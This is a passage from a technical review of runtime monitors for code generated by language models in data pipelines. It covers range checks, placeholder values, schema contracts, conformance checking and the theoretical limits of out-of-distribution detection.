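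Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the invariants could expose 25 real bugs in open-source Java projects. They inferred invariants from each project's tests, leaving out those that revealed the bug, then ran the omitted tests to see whether any invariant broke. This closely resembles production, where invariants inferred from ordinary runs are checked on novel inputs. Oca exposed nine of the bugs and Daikon four. One of the bugs was in a procedure that calculates a sum of squared errors, which can never be negative. Both tools had inferred that the result is at least 0, but on one input rounding produced about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor would have fired on this error, which was far too small for a person to notice.

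*SemLoc* (2026) also found that properties stated by a language model work better than Daikon's for locating the faulty line in a program. The model's properties ranked the right line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. However, the model had access to failing tests, which are not available to a monitor meant to catch the first failure.

### Placeholder values

The choice between checking inputs and checking outputs matters most when a program combines many values into one. Suppose one of the meteorologist's stations gets a new logger that writes 9999.99 whenever its sensor is offline. If the other 23 readings that day are all 15 °C, the station's daily mean is

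(23 × 15 + 9999.99) / 24 ≈ 431 °C

An output check with limits of −40 and 60 °C catches this easily. Now suppose the script calculates a mean for a month of 30 days, and 719 of the 720 readings are 15 °C:

(719 × 15 + 9999.99) / 720 ≈ 28.9 °C

If one of 720 hourly readings is 9999.99 and the rest are about 15 °C, the mean is 28.9 °C instead of about 15, and the output check accepts it. Here, only a check on the input catches the error, because 9999.99 is out of range however many readings are averaged. One such value raises a mean of n readings by about 9,985/n degrees. If the other readings are 15, the mean stays below 60 when n is at least 222. A yearly mean would rise by only 1.1 degrees, which almost any range wide enough for ordinary years would accept.

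This mistake occurs in generated code. Khurana tested his system on 105 scientific data tasks and traced 18 failures to placeholder values such as 9999.99 and 9.99 × 10³², which had silently corrupted sums and averages. He eliminated these failures by adding a cleaning step to the template the system uses to generate its scripts.

A simple range check works well when the placeholder is impossible as a real value. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026) uses American school data in which columns of student counts also contain placeholder codes such as −9. A database query that sums such a column includes the −9 in total enrolment without warning. The total changes so little that an output check would miss the error, but a rule that no count may be negative catches every such code at the input. The paper's remedy is to replace the code with a missing value and keep the original in a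 separate column.

The same rule would fail on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *ITU-DESC* (2026) explains that the study commonly stores "Do not know" as −1 and "Prefer not to answer" as −3. But it also uses −10 for "Less than a year" and −7 for "None of the above", which are real answers. In one set of codes, every value is negative, and only −818 means the person did not answer. The researchers therefore identified non-answers from the written description of each code and replaced 3,994,257 values across 1,336 variables.

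Guessing which values are placeholders from the numbers alone can also remove good data. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) gives a constructed example of a column containing only the counts 0, 50 and 100. An automatic filter treats 100 as a placeholder and deletes it, and the software then classifies the column as having only two possible values. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) instructs its language model to treat a negative, large or rare number as a placeholder only if the number also repeatedly conflicts with something else in the table.

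The code can also turn a recognisable placeholder into an ordinary value. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well locally run language models write scripts to prepare survey data. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, produced scripts that ran without warnings, but one of them recorded some missing incomes as 1 instead of the correct value, −1. A check on the output would miss this error if 1 is a permitted value, and a check on the input would miss it because the script introduced it. The researchers found it only by comparing the results cell by cell with a correct version.

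### The cost of learned ranges

A learned range will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong, and a short calculation gives the rate. Suppose a monitor has recorded a value in n runs and fires when the next value lies below the minimum or above the maximum. Assume that the values are continuous, so that ties do not occur, and exchangeable, which means that every order of the values is equally likely. Any of the n + 1 values is then equally likely to be the largest, so the newest is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability, and it cannot be both. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

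2 / (n + 1)

The probability of a false alarm does not depend on the shape of the distribution. After 999 correct runs, it is 2/1,000, or 0.2%, for each value. A monitor that tracks 500 values in the same program therefore raises an average of 500 × 0.002 = 1 false alarm per input, even if the values are related to each other. If the values are independent, about 63% of inputs raise at least one false alarm. If they tend to move together, fewer inputs raise alarms, but those inputs raise several at once.

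Halving the false-alarm rate takes twice as many runs. With the range fixed after 999 runs, the 500 monitors would raise about 1,000 false alarms over the next 1,000 inputs. If each range widened to include every new value, as a DIDUCE mask does, the total would be about 690, but a real error would widen the range too.

Range checks based on short histories give many more false alarms. In *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management*, Saini, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a system for financial data that includes a range check based on the ten previous observations. If the values are exchangeable, such a check fires by chance with probability 2/11, or 18%. They demonstrated the system on bond indices with 21 numerical columns, where that rate would give almost four false alarms per period. Of the five checks they ran, only the range check fired, and they describe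 the values it flagged as no more than potential anomalies.

Prices are not really exchangeable, because each one depends on the one before. For a series that moves up or down at random from its previous value, the chance that the next value falls outside the range of the last ten rises to about 35%. Seasons have a similar effect, so the meteorologist's monitor would fire repeatedly in a normal July if it had learned its range from January to June. Values that repeat often, such as a count that is always 72, cause fewer alarms than the formula predicts.

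### Wider margins

Widening the range prevents some false alarms but can also make the monitor miss errors. The monitor of the script's daily mean learned limits of 4 and 32 °C. Adding 7 degrees on each side gives a range of −3 to 39 °C, so the heatwave with a mean of 38 °C no longer causes a false alarm. But suppose that on another night 71 readings are 12 °C and the last is −999. The wider range accepts the resulting mean of −2.0 °C, which the original range would have flagged.

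How much a margin reduces detection depends on the distribution. The table covers the case where each value follows a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, and an error shifts one value upwards by four standard deviations.

| Limits, in standard deviations from the mean | False alarms with 500 monitored values | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 per input | 84% |
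| 4 | 1 in about 32 inputs | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in about 3,500 inputs | 16% |

Real data usually have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. Wide margins would still catch large errors such as the $1.12 price and the 9999.99 reading, which fall outside almost any sensible limits. But even a margin of a billionth would miss the rounding error of −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

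Saini and colleagues also list two standard methods that make the range narrower. One sets limits at the 95th or 99th percentile. The other, Tukey's fences, usually sets a limit on each side of the middle half of the data, at a distance of 1.5 times the width of that half. A limit at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of normal values, or about five false alarms per input when 500 values are monitored. Tukey's fences flag about 0.7% of normally distributed values. After 999 runs, the plain minimum and maximum cause fewer false alarms than either method. The main advantage of percentile limits and Tukey's fences is that a few bad values in the history hardly move them, whereas a single 9999.99 would raise the maximum to 9999.99.

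Monitoring fewer values often helps more. With five values instead of 500, the same 999 runs give about one false alarm per 100 inputs. But somebody has to choose the five, and the monitor then misses errors that show up only in the others. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) notes that experts often need to adjust the constraints generated by two automatic tools, Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation.

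*PrismaDV* (2026) tries to automate part of that adjustment for generated data checks. When a check fails but the task that uses the data succeeds, the system counts a definite false alarm and uses it to improve the checks. A task counts as successful if it runs without failing, which is a risky standard for silent errors. A script that averages 9999.99 into a monthly mean also runs without failing, so the system would count a correct alarm as a false one.

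## Structural monitors

Some errors leave every value within its range. If the temperature script opens the first station's file twice and never opens the third, it still collects 72 plausible readings and prints a plausible mean. A structural monitor can catch this error because it checks the form of the data and the steps of the program. *Unreliable in Practice?* reports that generated code often omits basic input validation.

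### Tables, relations and steps

Structural rules fall into three families, which differ in what the monitor has to examine.

| What the monitor examines | A rule for the temperature script | An error that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The form of one table | Each station's file has a time column, a temperature column and 24 rows | A new logger writes one row every half hour, so the file has 48 |
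| The relation between a step's input and output | Adding station names to the readings leaves the number of rows unchanged | The list of names contains one station twice, so its 24 readings become 48 |
| The course of execution | The script opens each of the three files once and then averages | The script opens one file twice and another not at all |

Rules about form can be checked from the table alone, but they can involve several columns. *PrismaDV* gives the example of a program that emails a discount to every customer with a completed booking. The program needs an email address only in those rows. A table in which a single completed booking lacks an address would pass a limit on the overall share of missing addresses, and the program would crash.

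Rules that relate a step's input to its output need measurements from before and after the step. Some of these rules follow from the operation itself. A filter cannot add rows, and twelve monthly rainfall totals must add up to the year's total, apart from rounding. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, because an empty list would pass a check for order alone.

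Joins need the most care. A join combines rows from two tables that share a key, such as a station code. If key k occurs a_k times in one table and b_k times in the other, the number of matched rows is

Σ a_k × b_k, summed over all keys

A join leaves the number of readings unchanged when every reading's code occurs exactly once in the list of stations. Duplicate codes in that list increase the number. If codes do not match, for example because one table has "S1" and the other "s1", an inner join drops the unmatched readings, while a left join keeps them and fills the new columns with missing values. A monitor therefore has to check for extra rows, lost rows and missing values. In one case from Yan and colleagues, an inner join silently dropped a whole year of data.

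Rules about the course of execution need a log of what the program did, so somebody has to add statements that write one.

### Contracts and thresholds in ADP-MA

The main study of a structural monitor on generated code is Khurana's. In his system, ADP-MA, one AI agent plans a data pipeline and other agents write a Python function for each step. After each agent's code has run, a separate monitor checks the result using fixed rules, without calling a language model. Khurana argues that a model reviewing its own output would probably accept a table with too many rows if the column names were plausible, whereas a row count does not depend on the model's judgement.

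Before an agent writes the code for a step, the planning agent draws up a schema contract for it. The contract can specify

- which columns the input must have, and of what type
- which columns the step must add, keep or remove
- limits on values, such as a range, a list of permitted entries or a ban on duplicates
- whether the output should have the same number of rows as the input, fewer, more, or any number
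- further conditions in plain language.

ADP-MA puts the contract into the prompt used to generate the code. When the code runs, the system records any violation and the column involved, so the agent can identify what to fix. In Khurana's experiments, the same model wrote the contract and the code, so it could make the same mistake in both.

The monitor's thresholds, unlike the contracts, are the same for every task.

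| Measurement | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | – |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points | – |
| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Running time of an agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Share of the budget spent | 80% | 100% |

ADP-MA tries each function on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, and finally on all the data. If the function fails, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code, by default up to three times, before moving to a larger sample. This catches many mistakes with little computation, but some structural errors barely show up in a small sample.

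For example, generated code might join two tables of hourly measurements, each covering a year, by the hour of the day instead of the full date and time. If the samples consist of the first rows of each table, the join produces these results:

| Rows taken from each table | Rows after the join | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | none |
| 100 | 420 | 4.2-fold |
| 1,000 | 41,672 | 42-fold |
| 8,760 (the full year) | 3,197,400 | 365-fold |

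The first ten rows come from ten different hours, so each has only one match. At 100 rows the growth is still below the threshold. The monitor would fire at 1,000 rows, in time to prevent a table of more than three million rows.

Comparing samples would reveal the problem sooner. In most correct steps, the number of output rows either stays fixed or grows in proportion to the input, but here the ratio has already risen from 1 to 4.2 by the second sample. ADP-MA has a component that compares samples this way, but uses it only to decide whether it can skip the run on the full data. Khurana tested the component on 11 pipelines and reports 91% accuracy, or ten correct decisions. Skipping the full run saves time but may miss a rare fault that doesn't appear in the samples.

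### The join that multiplied the rows 260 times

Khurana's best example comes from an astronomy task. ADP-MA had to calculate the average Kp index, a measure of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field, from three files with 8,760 hourly measurements each. The files had no header row, but the generated code read them with a standard function that treats the first line as column names, so the first hour's measurements became the column names. It then joined the files on the wrong columns. This raised no error and produced a valid table, but with 260 times as many rows as it should have had.

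The monitor caught the problem on the 100-row sample. Its check on row growth fired, and its check on missing values fired because the share of missing values in the key column had risen by 45 percentage points. A join of two 100-row samples can produce at most 10,000 rows, or 100-fold growth, so the inflation must have built up over all three files. A rule-based diagnosis then classified the fault as a merge error. The planning agent revised the step so that the code would detect missing headers, supply the right column names and match the measurements by date and time. The next attempt passed. The task took 106 seconds and four calls to the language model, none of them from the monitor.

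A value-range monitor on the output would probably have missed this. If the code averages the right column, the result lies within the range of the Kp index no matter how often each measurement is repeated. The average may even be correct, because repeating every measurement the same number of times doesn't change the mean. Khurana describes the answer as wrong but doesn't give the figure. The row count is evidence of a faulty join, which somebody would want to know about even if the mean were right.

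The check caught this faulty join because the join changed the number of rows. A join on the wrong key can also produce a table of the expected size. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists such structurally valid but wrong results among the typical failures of AI agents that query company data.

### What Khurana measured

The astronomy case shows that the monitor can work, but not how often, and Khurana gives no count of its false alarms or misses. He tuned the thresholds on 30 tasks from six fields. He set the critical threshold at a 90% loss of rows because later steps in those tasks always produced wrong answers after larger losses. He acknowledges that other fields may need different thresholds.

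Khurana also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed. He removed refinement, which rewrites code after a failure, and critique, which reviews the plan before any code is written. He never removed the monitor. The test consisted of 100 database questions, each about a single table of 10 to 50 rows, so it could not reveal errors in joins between tables.

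The full system answered 61% of the questions correctly, and the version without refinement or critique answered 64%. In the discussion, Khurana nevertheless describes removing refinement and critique as a loss of three points. Chance could explain the difference, since three identical runs of the full system with the same model scored 60%, 60% and 64%.

The only measurement of the monitor alone is its running time, which averaged 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task out of a total of 16 to 37 seconds. That is short enough to leave the monitor on permanently. However, the experiments ran each pipeline only on the data ADP-MA had written it for, so they do not show how the monitor would perform months later on inputs that nobody anticipated.

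The RADAR experiments by Yan and colleagues come closer to measuring what runtime checks contribute. Switching validation off increased silent errors and lowered the scores on all three benchmarks, from 72.3 to 64.6, from 52.9 to 50.6 and from 52.4 to 42.2. These figures do not isolate the effect of the structural rules, because the researchers switched off the checks, the feedback to the agent and the automatic repairs together.

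RADAR also treats joins differently from ADP-MA. If a query joins two tables of several rows without a rule for pairing them, RADAR rejects it before execution, unless the agent states that it wants every combination. This works at any size. When the agent in the earlier example merged two five-row rankings into 25 rows, the table grew by 400%, which is below ADP-MA's threshold of 500%. (Khurana also describes the threshold as five-fold, and 25 rows would just reach that.)

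### Rules that suit one task and not another

Many correct steps drop most of their rows, as the filter for a rare disease does. If the temperature script reduces 72 hourly readings to one mean per station, three rows remain. This 96% loss is well past ADP-MA's critical threshold, even though the script did what the meteorologist wanted.

The same threshold can also be too loose. When one of three station files is missing, the script loses 33% of its rows and the monitor warns. When one of four is missing, the script loses 25% and the monitor does not warn, although the error is the same.

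A task-specific contract solves both problems by stating that this step should produce one row per station, each based on 24 readings. ADP-MA's contracts can express only part of this. They can require fewer rows than the input, which allows the legitimate averaging but would also accept a table with one station missing. An exact number would have to go into the plain-language conditions, which a simple rule cannot check. Khurana also doesn't explain whether a contract that expects fewer rows switches off the general threshold for lost rows.

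*PrismaDV* derives its checks from the program that will use the data. A language model identifies the columns the program uses and traces the lines of code that depend on them. It then writes the program's assumptions in plain language and converts them into executable checks. The system discards any check that fails on a sample of good data.

The researchers tested this on 60 programs that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They corrupted batches of data and asked, for each program and batch, whether the corruption would do harm. The corruption was harmless in 827 of the 1,500 cases, for instance because the program never used the damaged column. In the other 673, the program crashed or the data violated one of the program's assumptions. Two of the tools compared, Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation, generate checks from the data alone.

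| Source of the checks | False alarms (827 harmless cases) | Misses (673 harmful cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 140 (21%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |

Deequ missed the fewest harmful batches, but only because it rejected most batches. It flagged 84% of the harmless ones and 83% of the harmful ones, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether the program would handle a batch correctly. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Deequ, since every batch was corrupt and it often correctly detected that the data had changed. It would presumably raise fewer alarms on clean data.

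The main drawback of the task-specific checks is the number of harmful cases they miss (last column). With GPT-5, they produced about a sixth as many false alarms as Deequ but missed nearly half of the harmful cases. The version with Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like a better compromise where misses do serious harm, because it missed only 27 more cases than Deequ and raised 60% fewer false alarms. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The test covered only programs that read a single table, so it didn't measure how the checks handle joins such as the one in the astronomy task.

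Task-specific contracts also take work to maintain, because each program needs its own and somebody has to revise it when the program or the data changes. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) presents an interface for making these revisions. In its example, PrismaDV has inferred that an order's status must be "cleared", "in progress" or "cancelled", but "pending" is also valid. A person who knows this can correct the plain-language assumption, and the system generates a new check. Without the correction, the first batch with a pending order would fail, and the system would hold back the whole batch until an engineer had looked at it.

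Some contracts can catch errors before any data arrives. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes Bauplan, a data platform for people and AI agents that uses table contracts the way programming languages use types. If one step supplies a column called "temp" and the next requires "temperature", a contract check can reject the pipeline before it runs. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) extends the contracts to pipelines that combine several programming languages and database engines. But checks on the code alone cannot replace a runtime monitor, because they cannot count the rows in a file that has not arrived yet.

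### Comparing a log with the expected steps

A program can follow the wrong steps and still produce a table of the right form and size, for example when the temperature script reads one station twice. Conformance checking looks for such errors by comparing a log of the program's steps with a model of the permitted sequences. The method comes from process mining, the analysis of event logs from business and technical processes.

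Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, applied it to software in five stages.

1. Designers draw the expected steps as a diagram and convert it into a Petri net, a formal model that defines every permitted sequence, including choices, loops and parallel branches.
2. A language model receives the diagram and the program's source code, and inserts statements that log each step under its name in the diagram.
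3. The team runs the program's tests to collect logs of normal behaviour.
4. For each log, an algorithm finds the permitted sequence that fits best and counts the mismatches.
5. A detector learns which mismatches are usual in normal runs and flags runs that differ from them.

The fitness of a run summarises how well its log agrees with the model:

fitness = 1 − (mismatches in the best fit) / (mismatches if no step matched)

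The temperature script should open file 1, open file 2, open file 3, average and print. If it skips file 3, the log has four steps and the model has five, so up to nine mismatches are possible. The one mismatch gives a fitness of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If the script opens file 1 twice and never opens file 3, the log has one extra step and one missing step, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. Averaging before opening file 3 also gives 0.80, because a step in the wrong place counts once where it occurred and once where it should have.

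The test program was a Python prototype of Start of Mission, the procedure a train follows before a journey under the European signalling standard. The on-board computer checks the driver's identity, registers with a control centre, reports the train's position and gets permission to move. The researchers wrote 50 tests that took different routes through the procedure, and had four language models insert the logging statements.

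None of the test runs was faulty, so a correct program with perfect logging would have had a fitness of 100%. Average fitness was 86.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43.8% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Missing and duplicated log entries explain at least part of the gap. The two best models had trouble with similar steps, which suggests that the prototype may also have departed from the diagram.

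The detector therefore has to tolerate some mismatches. The best detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the mismatch counts of normal runs and reproduces those of unusual runs poorly. Vitale and colleagues tested it on logs of normal runs that they had altered by deleting steps, adding unknown ones or swapping their order. It detected 94.9% of the altered runs. Its AUC was 93.7%, which is the probability that it scores a random altered run as more anomalous than a random normal one.

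A simple threshold on fitness detected only 40.9%. It detected swapped steps better (AUC 85%) than deleted steps (62%) or added ones (56%), perhaps because a misplaced step counts twice.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers altered logs instead of putting faults into the program, and made an average of three changes per run, so a single skipped step would presumably be harder to detect. Faulty runs were also unusually common in the test set, making up about 150 of the 174. Judging by the published percentages, the autoencoder flagged 18% of the normal runs, or about four of 24. At that rate, 1,000 runs of which ten were faulty would produce about 180 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

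The monitor also depends heavily on how the logging statements are written. When Vitale and colleagues applied the detector trained on Sonnet's logs to those from the other three models, the AUC fell to 79%, 45% and 35% (50% is no better than guessing). If a model rewrites a generated program and places the logging statements differently, the old monitor may be useless until somebody retrains it. The study is otherwise only indirect evidence about generated code, because the AI models added logging to an existing program.

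*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* applies a related idea to database queries that a language model writes. Before writing the query, the model writes an execution contract that lists the planned operations in order, such as filter, join, group and sort. A program can then check whether the query contains them. In a test on 100 questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, writing the contract first made little difference. The share of queries that passed a check of their operations against a reference query rose from 39% to 40%, and the share of correct answers from 20% to 24%.

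Without a contract, 11 of the 20 correct answers came from queries that failed the check. Some of those queries may have been wrong and matched the expected answer by luck, so they could return wrong answers as soon as the data changed. Others may have used a different but equally valid set of operations, making the failed check a false alarm. A monitor in production would not have the reference query. It could compare the generated query only with the model's own contract, so it would not detect an operation missing from both.

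## Why some misbehaviour cannot be recognised the first time

Better rules and longer records prevent many misses, but not all. A wrong run can produce the same values as a right one. A learned monitor usually has no examples of the failure it is supposed to catch. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs will flag some correct runs and accept some faulty ones, because a program can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. The mathematical limits apply to monitors of any program, including generated code. The experiments tested image classifiers, AI agents and chatbot conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about generated programs.

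### When wrong runs look like right ones

If one of the meteorologist's stations switches to Fahrenheit, a reading of 50 °F falls within the specified range of −40 to 60 °C and is accepted as 50 °C. A monitor that receives only the number cannot distinguish the two, so any rule that rejects one also rejects the other. Fahrenheit readings from −40 to 60 all pass the range check, so it misses the error whenever the true temperature is between −40 and 15.6 °C.

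A check on the printed mean has the same difficulty. If the true temperature at all three stations is T, the script prints

(T + T + 1.8T + 32) / 3

A monitor that has learned limits of 4 and 32 °C accepts the wrong mean whenever T is between about −5 and 17 °C.

The total variation distance measures how much such an overlap limits a monitor. Take any set of possible observations, such as all means above 32 °C, and compare how often right runs and wrong runs fall into it. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same observation. If P(A) is the share of right runs that fall into a set A, and Q(A) is the share of wrong runs, then

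TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

A monitor fires on some set A of observations. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A), so the definition leads directly to a bound:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is a standard result in hypothesis testing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to set an upper limit on how well an attacker can tell two sources of data apart, and constructs a case that reaches the limit.

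Suppose the true daily means are spread evenly between 4 and 32 °C. When one station sends readings in Fahrenheit, the script prints means spread evenly between 15.7 and 51.2 °C. About 54% of these are above 32 °C, where no correct mean falls. No other set of values has a larger difference in probability between the correct and printed means, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.54.

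| The monitor fires above | Wrong runs caught | Right runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 54% | 0% | 54 points |
| 25 °C | 74% | 25% | 49 points |
| 20 °C | 88% | 43% | 45 points |
| 15.7 °C | 100% | 58% | 42 points |

A lower limit catches more wrong runs but flags even more right ones. A more complex rule would not help either, because no rule based only on the printed mean can exceed 54 points.

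Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the bound to software that tries to detect AI-written essays. If the distance between a student's writing and AI output is 0.05 and the university allows a 1% false-alarm rate for that student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

Garland also considers a single detector used on many different writers. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the distance between their writing and the model's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag, on average, at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of the essays students wrote themselves. Fixed thresholds such as ADP-MA's have a similar problem when they are applied to many different programs.

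The distance between the distributions of right and wrong outputs can also be practically zero. Suppose the script opens the previous night's files by mistake. Over several years, yesterday's temperatures have practically the same distribution as today's, so the wrong means are just as plausible as the right ones. When two distributions are identical, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to 1 (*Distributed Channel Synthesis*, 2012). A monitor that flags 5% of right runs would therefore flag about 5% of wrong ones, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

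### Adding observations

The bound depends on what the monitor observes. Each mean looks normal on its own, but a monitor that also keeps the previous night's mean can detect that the script has printed exactly the same number twice, which rarely happens when the script opens the right files.

More generally, the total variation distance for two variables together is at least as large as the distance for either one alone, a basic property listed in *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014). An extra observation therefore never lowers the best difference a monitor could achieve, but it can make an actual monitor worse because each additional learned range adds false alarms.

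For the Fahrenheit file, the most useful extra observation is the reading at a neighbouring station. If the true temperatures at the stations never differ by more than 10 degrees, a monitor that fires on any larger difference would raise no false alarms and would catch the Fahrenheit file whenever the station is warmer than −15 °C. At 10 °C, for example, the file is 40 degrees too high. The comparison can fail if all three stations switch on the same night, because their readings may still be close. A column stating the unit would show which one the file uses, provided the logger fills it in correctly.

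It is hard to know in advance whether an extra observation is necessary, because calculating the distance requires knowing the distribution of wrong runs. Garland describes a partial solution for cases where examples of both correct and wrong runs exist. If a classifier separates equal numbers of them with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 90% means the distance is at least 0.8. An accuracy of 50% gives no useful bound, because a better classifier might separate them. A fault that existing monitors miss may therefore still be detectable.

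### Learning from right runs alone

The best limit for the Fahrenheit error was easy to find because the distributions of correct and incorrect means were both known. But before the first failure, a learned monitor can be trained only on correct runs.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is enough. In its set-up, a learning algorithm receives examples of normal cases and then has to classify new cases, some of which are abnormal. It must work across a family of possible situations, each with its own normal and abnormal distributions. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation in the family.

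If the family includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because normal and abnormal cases can overlap. Fang and colleagues found that detection can be unlearnable even if the two never overlap. Their proof covers classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how large a set of cases the rules can divide in every possible way. Such classes are normally learnable when the algorithm has labelled examples of both normal and abnormal cases.

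Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the problem remains even when the rules are unrestricted. Their proof uses an example simple enough to follow without the algebra.

Suppose normal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every fault produces the value 2, faults are easy to reject. Now suppose instead that normal values never fall in a gap one millionth wide somewhere between 0 and 1, and that every fault produces the same value inside this gap. A sample of 1,000 values drawn from the full interval has a 99.9% chance of missing the gap, in which case the learner receives the same examples whether or not the gap exists.

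If the learner accepts the whole interval, it misses every fault in the gap, but if it rejects all the spaces between its examples, it flags almost every new normal value. It cannot reject only the gap, because the examples don't show where the gap is. More examples would reveal this gap but not a much narrower one.

Garov and Chaudhuri also calculated how badly a learner can do. If a share α of new cases is abnormal, then for every learner there is some situation without overlap in which its expected error is at least

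α(1 − α)

If 10% of cases are abnormal, the best error rate that can be guaranteed for all such situations is 9%. A monitor that accepts everything is wrong in 10% of cases, so this guarantee is hardly better than having no monitor.

### What makes detection learnable

A monitor can learn to detect faults if normal and abnormal values are always at least a known distance apart. It can then accept any value within that distance of an earlier normal value and reject everything else. It never accepts a fault, because faults are always further away, and its false alarms become rarer as it records more normal values. The placeholder −999 is an ideal case, since it is 959 degrees below the lowest plausible temperature. A reading of 50 °F is much harder to detect if the station could really reach 50 °C, because both would appear as 50.

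Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two senses of "learnable". In the stronger, uniform sense, some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to reach the required accuracy in every situation in the family. In the weaker, non-uniform sense, the learner eventually reaches that accuracy, but no single number of examples is enough for every situation. A minimum distance guarantees only non-uniform learnability, unless there is also a known limit on the size of the normal region, in which case learnability is uniform.

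Their proof contains a formula for a sufficient number of examples. Suppose the monitor checks n values together, the normal region is at most R across, and faults are more than τ away from it. The monitor reaches an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − ε, after

N = (M / ε) × ln(M / ε) examples, where M = (2√n × R / τ)ⁿ

The table shows the result for a region 100 degrees across and an error of 1%.

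| Values checked together | Distance to the nearest fault | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 degrees | 2,400 |
| 1 | 1 degree | 198,000 |
| 2 | 1 degree | 127 million |
| 3 | 1 degree | 92 billion |

The meteorologist's script reads 72 temperatures a night. If the readings were independent, it would collect 2,400 in about a month and 198,000 in seven and a half years. These numbers cover the worst case, and real readings cluster, so far fewer may be enough. But their rapid growth shows that adding observations can make wrong runs much harder to learn about, even if it makes them easier to separate in principle. It therefore helps if somebody chooses the relation in advance. The difference between two stations is a single number, and the monitor can learn its range much faster than every normal combination of the two readings.

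Detection is also learnable if normal and abnormal cases do not overlap and one of their densities is smooth. A density describes how common values are around each point, and Garov and Chaudhuri require a known limit on how quickly it can change. A smooth normal density would have to fall gradually to zero around the hidden fault between 0 and 1, leaving a visible dip in the record, whereas the gap in the proof has sharp edges and can be arbitrarily narrow. If the abnormal density is smooth instead, only a few faults can lie very close to normal values. As with a minimum distance, smoothness gives the stronger kind of learnability only if the size of the normal region is also bounded.

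If the normal values form one unbroken interval and every fault lies outside it, accepting everything between the observed minimum and maximum is a valid method, even in the stronger sense. For two or more values checked together, the corresponding method accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples, but this can fail badly. For example, if nearly all normal cases lie exactly on a circle, a polygon drawn through a few thousand of them touches the circle only at its corners, so the monitor would reject almost every new normal case.

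Methods that estimate densities from data can also fail in practice. Salehi and colleagues report that autoregressive models, which predict data one piece at a time, can assign a higher probability to abnormal samples than to normal ones, even though the abnormal samples were not in the training data.

### What the theorems mean for a particular program

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no single method does well on every problem. It applies to families of situations in which cases can occur with any frequencies and there are arbitrarily large sets of cases where any division into normal and abnormal could be the true one. However many examples a method uses, some situation in the family gives it an expected error of at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, where α is the fraction of cases that are abnormal. If 10% of cases are abnormal, the expected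 error is at least 10%, which is no better than accepting everything.

This rules out a monitor that works for every possible program after a fixed number of runs. Fang and colleagues also conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, and recommend using different algorithms for different circumstances.

For each method, the proof chooses the situation in which that method does worst, so the theorem does not show that the faults of any particular program, such as the temperature script, are undetectable. Accidental faults are unlikely to match a monitor's weaknesses so closely, although an adversary can choose inputs that look normal. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection may be easier in average cases than in the worst case, which could help explain why it often works reasonably well in practice.

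The inputs of a real program are also finite. Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable when the number of possible cases is finite and the monitor can use almost any rule. A temperature with one decimal place between −40 and 60 °C has only 1,001 possible values, and a monitor could eventually collect all the common ones. But a night of 72 readings has about 10²¹⁶ possible combinations, too many for any record to cover, so the monitor still needs some assumption about which combinations are alike. For an averaging script, it can reasonably assume that the order of the readings doesn't matter, which removes most of the combinations.

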